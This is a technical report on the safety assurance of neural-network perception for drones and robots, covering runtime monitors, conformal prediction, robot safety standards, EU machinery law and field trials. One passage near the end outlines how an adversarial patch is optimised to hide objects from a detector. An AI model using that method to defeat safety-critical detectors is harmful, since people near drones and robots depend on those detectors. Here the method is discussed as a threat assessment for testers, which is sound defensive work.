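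Consistency checks work best when engineers know what shape the right answer must have. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted a check that satellite-navigation receivers use to reject faulty signals. Their network marks the four corners of a runway in a camera image and estimates the uncertainty of each mark. Ordinary software then finds the aircraft position that best fits the four marks, calculates where the corners should appear from that position, and rejects the image if the marks are too far from those points given the estimated uncertainties.

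The researchers then shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres, copying a mistake the network had made. No aircraft position now fit all four corners, and the check clearly separated these cases from normal ones. It would not detect an error that moved all four corners consistently, because some wrong position would then fit them perfectly. A drone could use the same check on a landing pad with a painted marking of known size, but not on a paraglider, which may be anywhere in the sky or absent.

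### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin with a known success rate. Suppose the developers take 999 new images of aircraft and measure how many pixels of margin the network's box needed in each image to contain the whole aircraft. They sort these errors from smallest to largest, and the 950th is 12 pixels. If they enlarge every later box by 12 pixels on each side, it should contain the whole aircraft at least 95% of the time.

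For n such errors and an accepted miss rate α, the developers use the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025), which uses the method to decide when to sound an alarm, gives the guarantee as:

P(new error ≤ k-th smallest error) ≥ k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

This assumes exchangeability, which means that the n old errors and the new one were equally likely to occur in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it has a k in n + 1 chance of being among the k smallest. As with Hoeffding's inequality, the number of images matters but the network's size doesn't. A 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999 images, because with fewer, k would be larger than n and the list would have no kth smallest error.

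*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to two runway detectors. Both scored about 97% on the usual measure of accuracy, but only about 1% when a box also had to contain the whole runway. With a target of 70%, the method produced boxes that contained the whole runway 74% to 77% of the time, by making them 11% to 16% larger in each direction on average. The guarantee held, but a landing system would need a far higher target and therefore bigger boxes.

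Fog breaks exchangeability because errors in fog are larger than those in a calibration set recorded mostly in clear weather. Kim and Kim (2026), in *SCORE*, a study of drones in caves and collapsed buildings, tested this on recordings of real bad weather. A fixed margin meant to cover 90% of cases covered only 76% in dense fog. When they let the margin grow as the lidar received fewer reflections, coverage rose to 93% in dense fog but was only about 83% in light fog. Measuring visibility during the flight therefore helps a good deal but does not fully restore the guarantee.

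### What a monitor is worth

Suppose the network makes a dangerous error on one flight in 1,000, and the monitor catches 95% of those errors. An uncaught error then occurs on one flight in 20,000. To show that rate at 95% confidence by testing the whole system, the operator would need about 60,000 flights without an uncaught error. Testing the network and monitor separately would take about 3,000 flights without a dangerous network error, plus 59 errors for the monitor, all of which it must catch. Engineers can stage those 59 errors on a test range, as long as they resemble the ones that occur in service.

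The monitor will also raise false alarms. If it does so on 1% of flights, it will divert about 1,000 flights in 100,000 unnecessarily. That is more than ten false alarms for every real one, and diversions carry their own risk. If one in 200 ended in an accident, the false alarms would cause five accidents, as many as the errors the monitor missed.

The 95% describes the old network's errors, and a retrained network may make errors that the monitor is worse at catching. A monitor that judges perception therefore needs at least a partial retest after each update, though one that only guards a boundary does not.

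Perception monitors in published experiments are much weaker than this imaginary one. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues trained a small network to find runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in its training set. By their strict standard, it made an error on about one image in five. They then added three monitors. The first checked that the aircraft's position and angle matched the landing approach the network was designed for. The second compared simple properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with those of the training images. The third compared values inside the network with those recorded for correct detections.

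| Monitor in use | Errors let through, as a share of all images | Correct results rejected, as a share of all images | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Landing approach | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The last column, which follows from the other figures, makes the result look much worse. Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have left errors on about 12% of images, and the monitors left them on 10.5%. Only the monitor of internal values did clearly better than chance.

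Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to show how the kinds of monitor differ, and a real landing system could combine many frames before aborting. Even so, they conclude that monitors that reject this many good results aren't ready for safety-critical use.

### When fog affects the network and the monitor

A common-cause failure is a single event that defeats several protections at once. Examples in perception include fog, a dirty windshield in front of two cameras, and a power fault.

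Suppose half of the 100 dangerous errors happen in fog, where the monitor catches only 20% of them because it uses the same camera. It misses 40 of the 50 errors in fog and two or three of the 50 in clear air. About 42 errors remain in 100,000 flights, more than eight times the five that the designers expected. If they measured the 95% catch rate on clear days, their test results would not reveal the problem.

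A monitor that uses the same camera as the network can still detect fog. In the thickest fog that Dario and colleagues simulated, the monitor of image properties caught 96% of the network's errors by rejecting about 95% of all images. Rejecting that many images effectively means not flying, which is reasonable in thick fog. The monitor of internal values caught only 27% of the errors. But the image-properties monitor caught just 16% of errors under a medium blur resembling frosted glass, so its success in fog is weak evidence of how well it handles other disturbances.

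A second sensor helps if it is disturbed by different things from the first. Kim and Kim simulated lidar and a thermal camera, and measured the share of space near obstacles where each gave a reliable distance estimate. In clear air, lidar covered 21%, the thermal camera 44% and the two together 62%. In fog with eight metres of visibility, they covered 12%, 27% and 37%. The pair still covered more than either sensor alone, but fog cut all three figures by about two-fifths. A designer who multiplied the two clear-air failure rates as if they were independent would badly overestimate the protection in fog.

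### The aircraft that nobody detected

Run-time assurance works best when the monitor can detect that a command is unsafe. For example, it can compare a command with the map to check whether the network is steering the drone towards a boundary. But a network that misses a paraglider returns the same empty list as it would for an empty sky, and the drone breaks no limit that the monitor could check.

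The method requires the monitor to detect every failure of the network in all operating conditions. Fenn and colleagues consider this a basic difficulty because they doubt that such detection is feasible for perception. If the network misses an object entirely, there is no box to enlarge. Kim and Kim's guarantee covers only obstacles that the sensors have picked up, a limit they call "a property of the theorem rather than a fixable gap".

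The monitor can detect that an aircraft is missing from the list only by finding that aircraft on its own. But the designers used a neural network because they couldn't write a simple program to do that. Fenn and colleagues also cite a critique of giving monitors their own sensors, on the grounds that the main system's perception will surely have more resources than the monitor's. If the monitor were better at detecting aircraft, the drone might as well use the monitor's output for steering.

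Supporters can answer that the monitor has an easier job. It only has to detect that something is ahead, without telling a paraglider from a heron or planning an efficient route around either. More false alarms are acceptable than from the main detector because the drone responds by moving aside. Many warehouse robots already work this way, with a safety-rated laser scanner that stops the machine for anything in its path. The answer is convincing at a range of a few metres, but a drone needs to detect a paraglider from hundreds of metres away with a sensor light enough to carry, and birds will set off many of the alarms.

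Another reply is to monitor the conditions instead of the aircraft. Developers can measure how often the network misses paragliders at each level of visibility, and a separate visibility sensor can end the flight when visibility falls to a level where that rate is too high. This is practical and deals with fog, but somebody has to measure the miss rates and show that the list of conditions is complete, which is evidence that run-time assurance was supposed to make unnecessary. Some misses will also happen in good conditions, when the monitor won't end the flight.

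Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by making the drone wait for proof that the way is clear. A landing pad might carry a large printed pattern, and the monitor could forbid the descent unless every part of the pattern is visible. It would then stop the drone for a toddler, a dog or a garden chair without having to recognise any of them. Near walls and the ground, the drone can likewise treat as occupied any space that its lidar has not measured. This proof is not available in open sky, because empty air reflects almost nothing back to a lidar or radar, and a sensor that fails to pick up a paraglider gives the same reading.

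## How robot safety standards treat learned perception

Robot safety standards belong to functional safety, the engineering discipline that requires each function protecting people to reach a stated reliability. A manufacturer may use any neural network to find parcels, but it usually relies on simpler equipment, such as a laser scanner, to stop the robot for people, because engineers can calculate that equipment's failure rate. This works because a warehouse robot's scanner only has to look a few metres ahead, and at that range almost any solid object returns enough light to detect. If no echo comes back, the robot can treat the floor as clear, whereas a drone cannot make the same assumption about open sky.

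### A scanner that stops for anything

A warehouse robot might carry shelves at 1.5 metres a second, using cameras and a neural network to recognise pallets and steer around parked forklifts. A separate laser scanner sweeps a beam just above the floor. If anything enters a zone the designers set in advance, a safety controller brakes the robot, whatever the network has commanded. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs about 1.6 metres to stop, so the zone must reach at least that far. This is run-time assurance with an unusually safe recovery action, because a stationary robot rarely hurts anyone.

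The scanner can't tell a person from a cardboard box and doesn't need to. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, holds that AI can assist people but cannot count as a safety function. On this view, a camera that warns a forklift driver about pedestrians is welcome as long as the forklift is safe enough without it.

The drawback is that the robot stops for harmless objects, such as a scrap of plastic wrap, and can miss hazards. Its scanner covers only a single plane at ankle height, so it may not detect an arm reaching out from a shelf.

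### Performance levels

ISO 13849-1, the main standard for safety-related machine controls, grades protective functions by how often they may fail dangerously, that is, not work when needed. The grades run from a to e, with e the most demanding, which is the reverse of aviation's assurance levels.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit, expressed in hours |
|---|---|---|
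| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | one in 10,000 |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | one in 100,000 |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | one in about 330,000 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | one in a million |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | one in 10 million |

A parallel standard, IEC 62061, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) instead, and SIL 2 spans the same failure rates as level d. One robot would need 114 years of continuous operation to accumulate a million hours, but a fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 6,000 hours a year would do so in two months.

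Designers choose the level based on how badly the machine could injure someone, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. A 500-kilogram robot could crush a person, and people cross its path all day, but they can usually step aside, so it needs level d. If they couldn't, it would need level e.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists the inputs to the calculation: the redundancy of the design, the mean time to a dangerous fault, the share of dangerous faults the equipment detects itself, and resistance to common-cause failures. If a scanner develops a dangerous fault once in 100,000 hours, and its self-tests catch 95% of those faults and stop the robot, an undetected one occurs about once in 2 million hours. That rate is within level d, provided the design also has the redundancy the standard requires.

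But this arithmetic covers only equipment that breaks. If a network on a healthy computer fails to recognise a man in dark overalls, the calculated failure rate doesn't change, because nothing has broken. Designers could try to hold such misses to level d as well. If a robot has to stop for 20 people an hour and its network misses one person in 1,000, it will miss someone every 50 hours on average. To meet level d, it could miss no more than one in 20 million, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 60 million encounters without a miss.

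Scanner manufacturers test with a matt black target that reflects about 1.8% of the light, rather than running 60 million trials. Brighter clothing returns a stronger signal, so this one hard case covers most of the easier ones. Nobody can identify an equivalent of the black target for a neural network. DGUV Forum (2025) likewise concludes that classical methods cannot rigorously prove that AI systems are safe.

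Redundant hardware protects against processor failure, which the standard already covers, but not against a detector's mistakes. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype with two inexpensive processors working in parallel, and the use of a language model to turn written safety rules into checks that a computer can run. The paper presents the design as a path towards level d. But if both processors run the same detector, both will miss a person it fails to recognise, such as a man in dark overalls.

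### What the robot standards cover

None of the main robot standards bans neural networks, but they require reliability that developers have trouble demonstrating for a network. Several of the standards are still drafts.

| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | Industrial robots and the installations around them | Current edition 2025 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks, including many warehouse robots | Current edition 2023 |
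| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, a group of service robots | 2014 edition; ISO has been preparing a broader replacement |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance actively, on legs or wheels | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| Unnumbered project | Other industrial mobile robots | Working draft |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in functional safety, in any industry | Published January 2024, guidance only |
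| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Successor to TR 5469, in three parts | Part 3 a committee draft in April 2026 |

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 normally required performance level d for a robot's safety functions. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reports that the 2025 edition states requirements that the old one only implied, and Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards* adds that the new edition sorts robots into classes with matching requirements and test methods. One way to protect people near a robot arm is to track their distance and slow or stop the arm as they approach, which makes the sensor part of the safety function, so it has to reach the required level. Another way is to limit the arm's power and force so that a collision can't injure anyone, which needs no perception. The standard excludes airborne robots and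 service robots in places open to the public (ISO, 2025).

According to IBF Solutions, which sells product compliance software, the EU listed both parts of the standard under its Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. Manufacturers who follow them are therefore presumed to meet the legal requirements those parts cover. The directive applies only until 20 January 2027.

ISO 3691-4 requires performance level d for the function that detects people in a truck's path. Testers check detection with an upright cylinder about as thick as a leg and a horizontal one about as thick as a torso. This works for a scanner, which responds to any solid shape, but it is a poor test of a neural network. A network trained on photographs of people might ignore a cylinder, and one that had learned to recognise cylinders might still miss a crouching person.

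Walking robots pose a more basic problem, because braking the motors or cutting their power may make the machine fall on someone. According to the proposal for the new standard that ISO put to its members, ISO 3691-4 excludes robots with actively controlled stability, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier involved in the drafting, gives a three-year timetable starting in July 2025, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. Until then, a humanoid's designers have to work out a safe alternative to stopping, such as kneeling or sitting down. If the robot has to see that the floor is clear before it can kneel, perception is again part of the safety function.

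### The guidance on AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI used to design safety functions. It also sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can assure it. Engineers can develop class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II requires additional methods, which engineers can identify, while class III does not yet have an adequate set of methods.

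Under the grading, the warehouse robot's designers can leave the camera network largely out of the safety assessment if the scanner can always override the network and the network cannot interfere with the scanner. If they remove the scanner and rely on the camera to spot people, the network becomes part of the safety function, and they have to show that additional methods make up for everything ISO 13849-1 cannot measure. TR 5469 describes candidate methods but, as a technical report, sets no requirements.

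ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to supply requirements in its first part, guidance in its second and examples in its third. The comment period on the third part closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's listing for the project. TS 22440 will be published as a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It applies to most ground robots but excludes means of transport by air. Its preamble also leaves out risks from circulation on public roads, so pavement delivery robots may fall partly outside it. For example, the regulation might not cover a robot that hits a pedestrian while crossing a street.

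Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. Annex I lists the exceptions, and Part A of that list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to protect people. Manufacturers of these components must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved. The same applies when a manufacturer builds such a system into a machine, but the notified body then assesses only that system. Part B includes conventional devices that detect people, such as laser scanners. Manufacturers can still assess these themselves if they follow harmonised standards (those the EU has officially listed) that cover every relevant requirement.

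A network that keeps learning in service clearly belongs in Part A. Most robots, however, use networks that developers freeze before delivery, and the regulation never defines "self-evolving". Manufacturers who want frozen networks left out can point to the preamble, where the European Union exempts "software incapable of learning or evolving", since a frozen network can no longer do either. But the same sentence says the exempt software is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, and nobody programmed a network's ability to recognise people. The preamble also gives reasons why self-evolving systems need outside assessment, and two of them, dependence on data and opacity, apply fully to frozen networks.

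Intertek (2025), a testing company, concludes that frozen networks count as "self-evolving". The Danish Technological Institute, a notified body, reaches the same conclusion in *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions*, where its working definition includes training done before a system enters service. Both organisations gain from a broad reading because they sell services to manufacturers who need this kind of assessment. The broad reading is still better, since a narrow one would exempt nearly all the systems that prompted the rule, though the word "self-evolving" fits it awkwardly.

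The European Commission could settle most of the doubt in its guide to the regulation, although the guide will not be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission has released four chapters, on subjects such as vibration and seat belts, but that in October 2026 the drafting group had not fully approved the text on AI safety functions.

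Whether Part A covers frozen networks matters less for a person-detecting camera sold on its own than for a detector that a robot maker builds into its own machine. Even if Part A excluded frozen networks, the camera would still fall under Part B as a device for detecting people. Its manufacturer could avoid a notified body only by following a harmonised standard that fully covered the camera, and no harmonised standard for AI exists yet under the regulation. Part B does not list machines that contain a detection device, so a narrow reading of Part A might let the robot maker approve its own network.

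The manufacturer's duties continue after approval. For self-evolving systems with some autonomy, the regulation requires the machine to stay within its defined task and space and to record data on its safety-related decisions. The manufacturer must be able to produce that data for a year. Records of new versions of safety software must be kept for five years. The machine must not change its own settings in ways that could create a hazard, which largely rules out a safety detector that keeps learning while in use. A manufacturer that retrains the network would also have to return to the notified body, at least to show that the change had not affected compliance.

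The AI Act would have added a second set of obligations to these, but since the 2026 amendment only a few of its provisions apply directly to machinery, mainly the rule that classifies products as high-risk and the articles that amend other laws. The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, these must reflect the Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Until the machinery rules have AI standards of their own, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show compliance.

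DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from a technology industry association, welcomed the change and estimated that it would save a typical smaller manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, a commentary in Social Europe, called the decision "so concerning" because AI now performs functions whose failure can kill. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French occupational risk body, takes the middle position that the EU has moved the obligations and that their effect depends on rules the Commission has yet to write. Between January 2027 and August 2028, workers' main legal protection against a bad learned detector will be assessment by a notified body, but nobody has officially settled which detectors need it.

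### Why some engineers want the network inside the safety case

Keeping learned perception out of safety functions works best indoors, on flat floors, where stopping causes little disruption. On a pavement, a scanner that reacts to every solid object will stop a delivery robot for tall grass, a kerb or a bag in the wind. Designers could shrink the zone in which an object triggers a stop, but the robot would then have less room to stop for a child. To tell a child from a bag, the robot needs a system that recognises people.

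Factories have a milder version of the problem. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) argue that conventional protection often restricts autonomous machines too much. A prototype from their institute, Fraunhofer IKS, uses a camera and AI to distinguish people from other things and is meant to outperform light barriers (*PROTECT*). In a white paper on the work, the institute acknowledges that technical and legal obstacles still keep AI out of safety-critical settings. For a development process, the researchers turned to ISO/PAS 8800, which was written for road vehicles.

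Engineers who take this view usually propose a safety case, which consists of a claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use, an argument for that claim, and evidence for each step. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 and written mainly for self-driving cars, requires a safety case for the whole product. It lists hazards and common mistakes that developers must address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for perception.

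AMLAS, a method from the University of York, builds a safety case for the learned component. Developers define the component's safety role, write its requirements, manage the data, train the model, verify it and deploy it. These stages resemble EASA's W-shaped process, but each one produces a written part of the safety argument that critics can challenge.

For a 30-kilogram delivery robot that travels at 1.5 metres a second, the top claim might be that it will not seriously injure a pedestrian in its path on dry pavements in daylight. The argument is that the robot will stop in time if its network reports the pedestrian at three metres, and that a pedestrian whom the network misses will get no more than a gentle bump. Each part then needs its own support:

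| Supporting claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Three metres is enough room to stop | Brake tests on slopes with worn tyres; longest stop 1.9 metres | Wet leaves on a dry day |
| The training and test images cover the people and conditions on the route | Counts by light, clothing, posture and walking aid | A condition that nobody listed |
| The network misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000 | 2,995 staged approaches without a miss | Volunteers may not move like pedestrians |
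| The robot runs the network that the developers tested | Repeat of the tests on the robot's own computer | A later update |
| A missed pedestrian suffers no serious injury | Impact measurements, and a contact bumper that stops the motors without the network | A frail person who falls |

If ten people an hour step into the robot's path, a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 means one missed pedestrian every 100 hours. The third claim is therefore not enough on its own, and the case depends mostly on the fifth, in which the robot's low mass and a simple switch protect people. The developers could not make the fifth claim for a 500-kilogram truck, so they would need far better evidence about the network. The position is strong for light, slow robots and much weaker for heavy ones, at least with the evidence developers can produce today.

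People who write safety cases also tend to look for reasons to believe the claim they started with. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. UL 4600's remedies include an independent assessor and a requirement to keep checking the claims in service. The delivery robot's bumper records every contact, so if it registers one every 20 hours, the operator will know something in the argument is wrong.

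### What has been certified

Nobody appears to have obtained certification in 2025 or 2026 for a learned sensor that keeps a robot from hitting people. The new certificates have gone to sensors that measure distance in three dimensions. Begg (2026) reported in June, in *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*, that the Norwegian company Sonair had obtained one for a sensor that locates objects by sound. Sonair had announced performance level d as its target. Detecting an echo does not require a neural network, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the certificate covers one.

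An earlier device from the German sensor maker Sick used light instead. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* describes the device as a camera, certified to level c, that times reflected light to monitor a volume rather than a flat plane. Its safety range is two metres, according to Robotics & Automation News (2023). Level c is one level below what ISO 3691-4 requires for detecting people, so on a driverless truck the camera can supplement a laser scanner but not replace it.

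Sick sells a camera system whose AI recognises people. According to All About Industries' *Prevent Accidents With AI-Supported Sensor Solution*, it gives selective warnings around mobile machines, which makes it the kind of assistance system DGUV accepts. LUIS Technology's *World innovation* advertises an AI camera "with safety features" for commercial vehicles, which is not the same as claiming a performance level. A manufacturer with enough evidence can apply to the Danish Technological Institute, which already offers type-examination for a camera that detects people around robots.

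## Whether laboratory performance predicts reliability in the field

A laboratory score is useful evidence only if the detector performs about as well in service. EASA relies on this when it accepts results from a developer's test set, and the FAA does when it accepts measurements of a finished model. So do operators who simulate encounters and designers who measure how often a monitor catches a network's errors.

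Laboratory performance may not predict reliability in the field for three reasons. First, the drone may meet conditions that are missing from the data, which researchers call distribution shift. Second, something such as rain on the lens may degrade the input, or somebody may design an input to fool the network. Third, developers may measure something other than the hazard. For example, they might count the frames in which the network detects an aircraft, when the drone needs to detect it once, in time to avoid a collision. An error bound calculated from a test set does not account for these problems, because it holds only if use in the field resembles the test.

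### Counting frames or counting encounters

Suppose a network misses an aircraft in 10% of frames, and an approaching aircraft appears in 20 frames before the drone has to turn. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing it in all 20 would be 0.1²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. But if in 2% of encounters the network misses the aircraft in every frame, perhaps because it is small and grey and flying in front of hills, the drone will fail to detect 2% of approaching aircraft before it has to turn.

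The frame count hides this. Developers would measure the same 10% if the network missed every frame in those 2% of encounters and about 8.2% of frames in the rest:

frames missed = 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.082 ≈ 0.10

encounters missed = 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.082²⁰ ≈ 0.02

If retraining the network cuts the 8.2% miss rate for the other aircraft to 1%, the overall miss rate per frame falls from 10% to 3%, but the drone still misses one aircraft in 50. If the network instead learns to detect the grey aircraft in half of the frames, the overall rate falls only to 9%, but the drone misses hardly any aircraft entirely, provided the remaining misses are scattered across frames.

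Developers also have to decide what counts as a correct answer, and that choice can change which detector scores higher. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) trained one runway detector only on runways seen from inside the intended approach path, and another that also learned from runways seen from slightly outside it. When only runways seen from inside the path counted, the first detector scored 0.70 and the second 0.63, where 1 is perfect. When runways seen from outside it counted too, the scores were 0.65 and 0.69.

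The ranking reversed although neither network had changed. Under the stricter rule, the second detector was penalized for reporting real runways just outside the limits. It found 7,808 of these 8,178 runways, and the first detector found 4,632. A safety engineer would have to decide whether reporting such a runway is dangerous or helpful, because that cannot be determined from the score.

### Rain, dust and darkness

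In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors that search-and-rescue drones might use to find people on the ground. They altered two collections of real daylight images to imitate nine conditions, each at three strengths. They set each detector's score threshold on clear images and kept it fixed, as an operator would have to during a flight. The table gives the share of people found under six of the conditions at full strength, with the range across the three detectors.

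| Condition | Video frames from lower altitude | Photographs from high altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 88–89% | 75–79% |
| Rain | 78–86% | under 6% |
| Glare from water | 63–67% | 61–68% |
| Motion blur | 33–48% | under 1% |
| Smoke | 30–39% | 15–41% |
| Dust | 5–16% | 7–10% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

The rain result partly reflects how the researchers built the test. They scaled the streaks and blur to the image size, so the strongest blur smeared the large photographs across 100 pixels and the small video frames across 16, although most people in both were between 32 and 96 pixels in size. A claim that a detector "works in rain" therefore means little without the target's size in pixels.

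Results for one kind of haze do not carry over to another. The strongest smoke and the strongest dust reduced image contrast by nearly the same amount, but one detector found 39% of the people in the smoky video frames and 6% in the dusty ones. The researchers don't know which feature of the dust caused the difference.

The strongest low-light setting left about one twenty-second of the original light, which the paper compares to a dim dusk, and none of the detectors found anybody. Even with a third of the original light, one detector went from finding 79% of people in the high-altitude photographs to finding none. Another still found 45% in the same pictures, so people were still visible in the data, at least at that light level.

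Real darkness gave a similar result. Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran one detector on 300 night images from drones, and it found 2 of the 759 people in them. The images showed city scenes, whereas the detector had trained on staged rescues, so darkness may not be the only cause. In most of the tests, the boxes that remained were still in the right place, but the others disappeared. A person watching a screen with no boxes could not tell whether the ground was clear or the detector had failed.

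Fog gets less attention than it should. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), which studies ground-based cameras that watch for drones, points out that developers mostly build and test these systems in clear air. A widely used dataset for this task contains no recordings made in bad weather.

### Simulated runways and real ones

Developers can rarely photograph every runway at night or in snow, so they generate images with flight simulators, which also label each image automatically. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested how well detectors trained on simulated images work on real photographs. They trained one detector on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports, and others on 10,000 simulated images of 199 airports, with or without the real images. Half of the simulated images showed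 runways at night, but no detector was trained on real night images. They tested every detector on 200 real daytime images and 200 real night images from eight other airports.

| Training images | Score by day (out of 100) | Score by night (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Real, daytime only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Simulated, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, with training that aligns real and simulated runways | 67.5 | 43.8 |

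The simulated images recovered about two-thirds of what the first detector lost at night. Some of that gain may come from training on ten times as many airports, since the researchers did not report how a detector trained on simulated daytime images alone performs at night. But adding simulated daytime images raised the daytime score by less than seven points, so the variety of airports probably explains only part of the 28-point gain at night. The best detector was still about 24 points worse at night than by day.

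Bougacha and colleagues compared five sources of artificial images: three that drape satellite pictures over a model of the Earth, and two flight simulators. A detector trained only on images from one of the simulators, X-Plane, did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four sources. The detector trained on all five sources did best overall.

Chigot and colleagues also used X-Plane, and their detector trained only on simulator images matched the one trained on real photographs when tested on real daytime scenes. The two teams used different networks and images, so the results don't contradict each other. But they suggest that a developer can't predict how a detector will perform in flight from how well it transfers from one simulator to another.

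### Confident mistakes and printed patterns

A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. *AegisBench* gives some idea of how far detectors are from this. Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose every threshold by the same rule, which gave 0.96 for one detector and 0.30 for another on the same video frames. A box with a score of 0.9 would be discarded if it came from the first detector but would count as a strong detection if it came from the second.

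Vinaykumar and Kamasani found that on clear images, 97% of the boxes that the first detector scored at 0.96 or higher contained a person. Under strong glare, only 51% of the boxes with such scores contained a person, and the number of false reports rose from 33 to 655.

Developers often correct overconfidence by dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into scores. They choose the constant that makes the scores match how often the network is correct on a set of labelled images. A constant that lowered the scores under glare to about a half would also lower the correct scores on clear images to about a half. The correction would have to change with the light, so developers would need labelled images from each condition and a way to recognise that condition in flight.

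Better calibration cannot help when the network misses a person, because there is no box whose confidence can be adjusted. Lowering the threshold would not have fixed the low-light results either. The researchers calculated a score that takes every threshold into account, and it fell to 0.01 or less for all three detectors when the low-light effect was at full strength.

An attacker can hide an object from a detector with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that makes the detector overlook whatever carries it. To design one, the attacker pastes a random pattern into many pictures at different sizes, angles and brightness levels, calculates how each pixel in the pattern affects the detector's score, and adjusts the pattern to lower the average score across the pictures. After many rounds, the pattern may work from most directions. The attacker needs the detector's network or one that behaves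 similarly, and the pattern must still work when printed, shadowed or creased.

Distance limits what an adversarial patch can do. Through a camera that spreads 4,000 pixels over 60 degrees, a one-metre poster covers about four pixels from a kilometre away, too few to show a pattern. From ten metres above a landing pad, it covers about 380. Patches are therefore a more plausible threat to a landing-site detector than to a detect-and-avoid system. A patch would also stay in view for the whole descent, so checking more frames would not help much. Testers who want to measure the danger have to print patterns and fly over them, because a patch that works in a digital image may not work when it is printed and filmed from the air.

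### Cameras, radar and pilots in flight

The Canadian trials of 2022 and 2023 are a good test of the frame calculation. NRC Canada mounted a camera system and two radars on a helicopter that stood in for a drone. Its pilots flew a propeller-driven training aeroplane and a smaller helicopter towards it on near-collision courses, 80 times in all. Instruments on both aircraft recorded their actual positions.

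Iris Automation's Casia X camera system missed 2 of the 59 intruders that appeared above the horizon and all 18 that appeared below it. The 18 misses are unlikely to be bad luck, because even a camera that normally found one such aircraft in six would miss 18 in a row less than 4% of the time. These hopeless cases made up nearly a quarter of the encounters, far more than the 2% assumed in the earlier example.

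The camera raised no false alarms, and NRC Canada suspects that tuning it to avoid them made it worse at finding aircraft against the ground. An Echodyne radar missed 10 of 49 intruders, with no obvious weakness below the horizon, but produced 2,812 false tracks, about 57 per encounter. The testers deliberately let many of these through because they could sort them out afterwards using the intruder's recorded position, which a drone in service cannot do. Echodyne replied that several settings were unsuitable. For example, the radar reported tracks with as little as 20% confidence, while the company would normally require at least 70% for this use.

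Iris Automation, by then part of uAvionix, replied that the trial used software from May 2022 and that later versions were much better at detecting aircraft seen against the ground. That may be true, but its reply gave no figures for the later versions.

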